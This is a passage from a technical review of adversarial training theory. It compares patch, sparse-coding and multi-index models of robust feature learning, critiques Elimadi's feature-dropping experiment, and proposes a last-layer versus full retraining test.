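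Suppose an image has one ear patch with strength 5 and 1,000 texture patches, each with strength 1. For the same initial overlap, the push is 5³ = 125 towards the ears and 1,000 × 1³ = 1,000 towards the texture, so the texture overlap grows eight times as fast. Once the network can classify the training images by texture, the loss is low and the network learns little about the ears. If an attacker can change every patch by up to 1, the texture can disappear completely, but the ears keep a strength of at least 4 and a push of at least 4³ = 64, so adversarial training favours the ears.

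Li and Li prove both outcomes for their data and report supporting experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Their result differs from purification mainly because the data differ. In the sparse-coding model, every feature is strong enough to be worth keeping, and the fragility comes from a small addition to each unit. In the patch model, robust and fragile features are separate, so a network can become robust by switching from the fragile features to the robust ones.

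### Discarding features

In the toy model that Elimadi published in August 2026, adversarial training removed all 70 weak features, and the model learned no replacements. These were exactly the features Elimadi had labelled non-robust.

However, the labels mostly reflect the features' size. The other 30 features were 30 times as large as the 70 weak ones. Because the network trained on squared reconstruction error, leaving out one of the large features adds 900 times as much error as leaving out a weak one. Together, the 70 weak features make up 70/(70 + 30 × 900), or about 0.3%, of the total squared signal.

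A non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, can be very useful to a classifier. Elimadi's weak features were fragile and nearly useless to the network, so dropping them is weak evidence about whether a classifier would drop a fragile pattern it depends on. Elimadi acknowledges that a reconstruction task can only approximate the distinction.

An earlier experiment in the same paper avoids this problem, because all 100 features had the same range. The adversarially trained network still dropped more of them than the cleanly trained one at all four sparsity levels. By a rough calculation, the perturbation radius was a third to a half the size of an active feature, so the attacker could not erase one. This result fits the superposition account better than the 70-feature result does, since a network with fewer features has less overlap for an attacker to exploit.

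However, Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels, where a feature is absent 78% to 90% of the time, because adversarial training consistently dropped more features in that range. At lower sparsity, both kinds of training dropped most features, and at 98% or more, both kept all of them. The experiment shows that adversarial training can cause a network to drop more features, but not how often it does. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the effective number of features in some networks and reduced it in others.

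Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with other features than the retained ones did, and offers this as a reason for dropping them. The stated method cannot support that claim because it computes interference from WWᵀ. The weight matrix W has 20 rows, one per hidden unit, and 100 columns, one per feature, so WWᵀ is a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden units with each other. Comparing features requires the 100 × 100 matrix WᵀW.

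Even if the code used the right matrix, the comparison would have a problem. Elimadi counts a feature as dropped when its column is shorter than 0.01, but normalizes the weights before measuring interference. If normalizing gives every column the same length, the directions of the dropped features come from tiny leftover weights that have almost no effect on the network.

### Changing only the last layer

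The mildest possible repair would leave all the hidden features alone. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, proved that this can be enough when the target is a multi-index model, meaning that it depends on the input only through a few directions:

average of y given x = g(u₁ · x, …, uₖ · x).

Here k is much smaller than the input dimension d. Standard feature learning can find these directions. The theorem shows that the same directions are also enough for the most robust predictor under squared error and ℓ2 attacks.

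The proof takes any predictor f and replaces it with its average h over all the coordinates that don't affect the target. It then shows that h is at least as robust as f:

1. Restrict the attacker of f to perturbations along the relevant directions, chosen without seeing the irrelevant coordinates. A weaker attacker cannot increase f's error.
2. Under any such perturbation, f's prediction equals h's prediction plus a deviation caused by the irrelevant coordinates. This deviation averages to zero, so f's average squared error equals h's plus the average squared deviation, and can't be smaller than h's.
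3. The restrictions make no difference to an attacker of h, because h ignores the irrelevant coordinates.

Robust learning can therefore happen in two stages. Clean training finds the directions, and adversarial training then adjusts only the last layer. The number of examples needed for the second stage doesn't depend on d.

Step 2 requires the strong assumption that the target and the relevant coordinates, taken together, are statistically independent of all the irrelevant coordinates. Suppose the target is x₁ and another input, x₂, is almost a copy of it. An attack of length ε can change the predictor x₁ by ε. The predictor (x₁ + x₂)/2 is almost as accurate but changes by only about 0.71ε, so the most robust predictor uses an input that the target does not depend on. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often near-copies. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues give counterexamples for correlated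 inputs and for ℓ∞ attacks, so the result can fail if either restriction is dropped.

The sparse-coding model is an even clearer case. Without noise, its label is the sign of Mw* · x, which depends on a single direction. If the theorem applied, the best robust predictor would need only that direction. But any predictor that uses only that direction is about as fragile as the linear classifier, which fails at a radius of 0.01 in the worked example. The network with one pure unit per feature withstands 0.19 because an input's position along Mw* is not independent of its other coordinates. Those coordinates contain information about which few features are present, and the network uses it to filter out small changes in the absent ones.

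Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues' experiments support clean training as a first stage more than they support changing only the last layer. On artificial data with 100 input dimensions and a target that depended on only one direction, networks did better when clean training came before adversarial training. On MNIST, ten epochs of clean training followed by ten of adversarial training gave 87.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, compared with 82% for eleven epochs of adversarial training alone. But the second stage on MNIST retrained every layer, so it did not test changing only the last one. The schedules were also short, and clean training may only have provided a head start. That would fit the tiny difference that Allen-Zhu and Li found on CIFAR-10 after longer training.

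### Which disagreements are real?

The findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things. A unit can keep nearly the same weights while the network's robustness changes greatly, and a kernel can rotate far from its random initialization under any kind of feature learning. Neither the change in weights nor the kernel's rotation measures the number of features. Elimadi's count depends on the length of each feature's column of weights, which nobody can compute for a photograph classifier without knowing its true features.

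Other disagreements come from different assumptions about the data. The theorems on sparse coding, patches and multi-index targets can all be correct, because each assumes a different relation between strong, weak and irrelevant features. They conflict only when applied to the same real network. In an image classifier, for example, it cannot be true both that clean training already provides all the features needed for robustness and that adversarial training must add some.

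To find out which, one could take a single cleanly trained image classifier and continue training it adversarially in three ways, measuring robust accuracy under the same strong attack each time:

| What adversarial training may change | What success would indicate |
|---|---|
| Only the last layer | The hidden features were already good enough, as in the multi-index theorem |
| All weights, in the linear approximation around the cleanly trained network | The hidden weights needed repair, but the kernel did not |
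| All weights, without restriction | If the other two fail, the network needed a different representation |

The purification theory predicts that the first kind of restricted training would fail, because every hidden unit contains the mixture and the last layer cannot easily separate it from the main feature. It predicts that the second would succeed, because removing the mixture hardly changes which units are active. If only unrestricted training worked, that would favour Li and Li's account, in which the network has to learn strong features that it had neglected. Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments with frozen kernels do not settle this, because they took the kernels from the random start or from partway through adversarial training, never from a cleanly trained network.

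Refitting a classifier to clean images with the adversarially trained network's kernel, as proposed earlier, would also test this disagreement. In the patch model, the units of a robust network barely respond to texture, so a new classifier built on its kernel could hardly use texture and should stay robust. In the sparse-coding model, fitting the clean data would add the dense mixture back and make the new classifier fragile.
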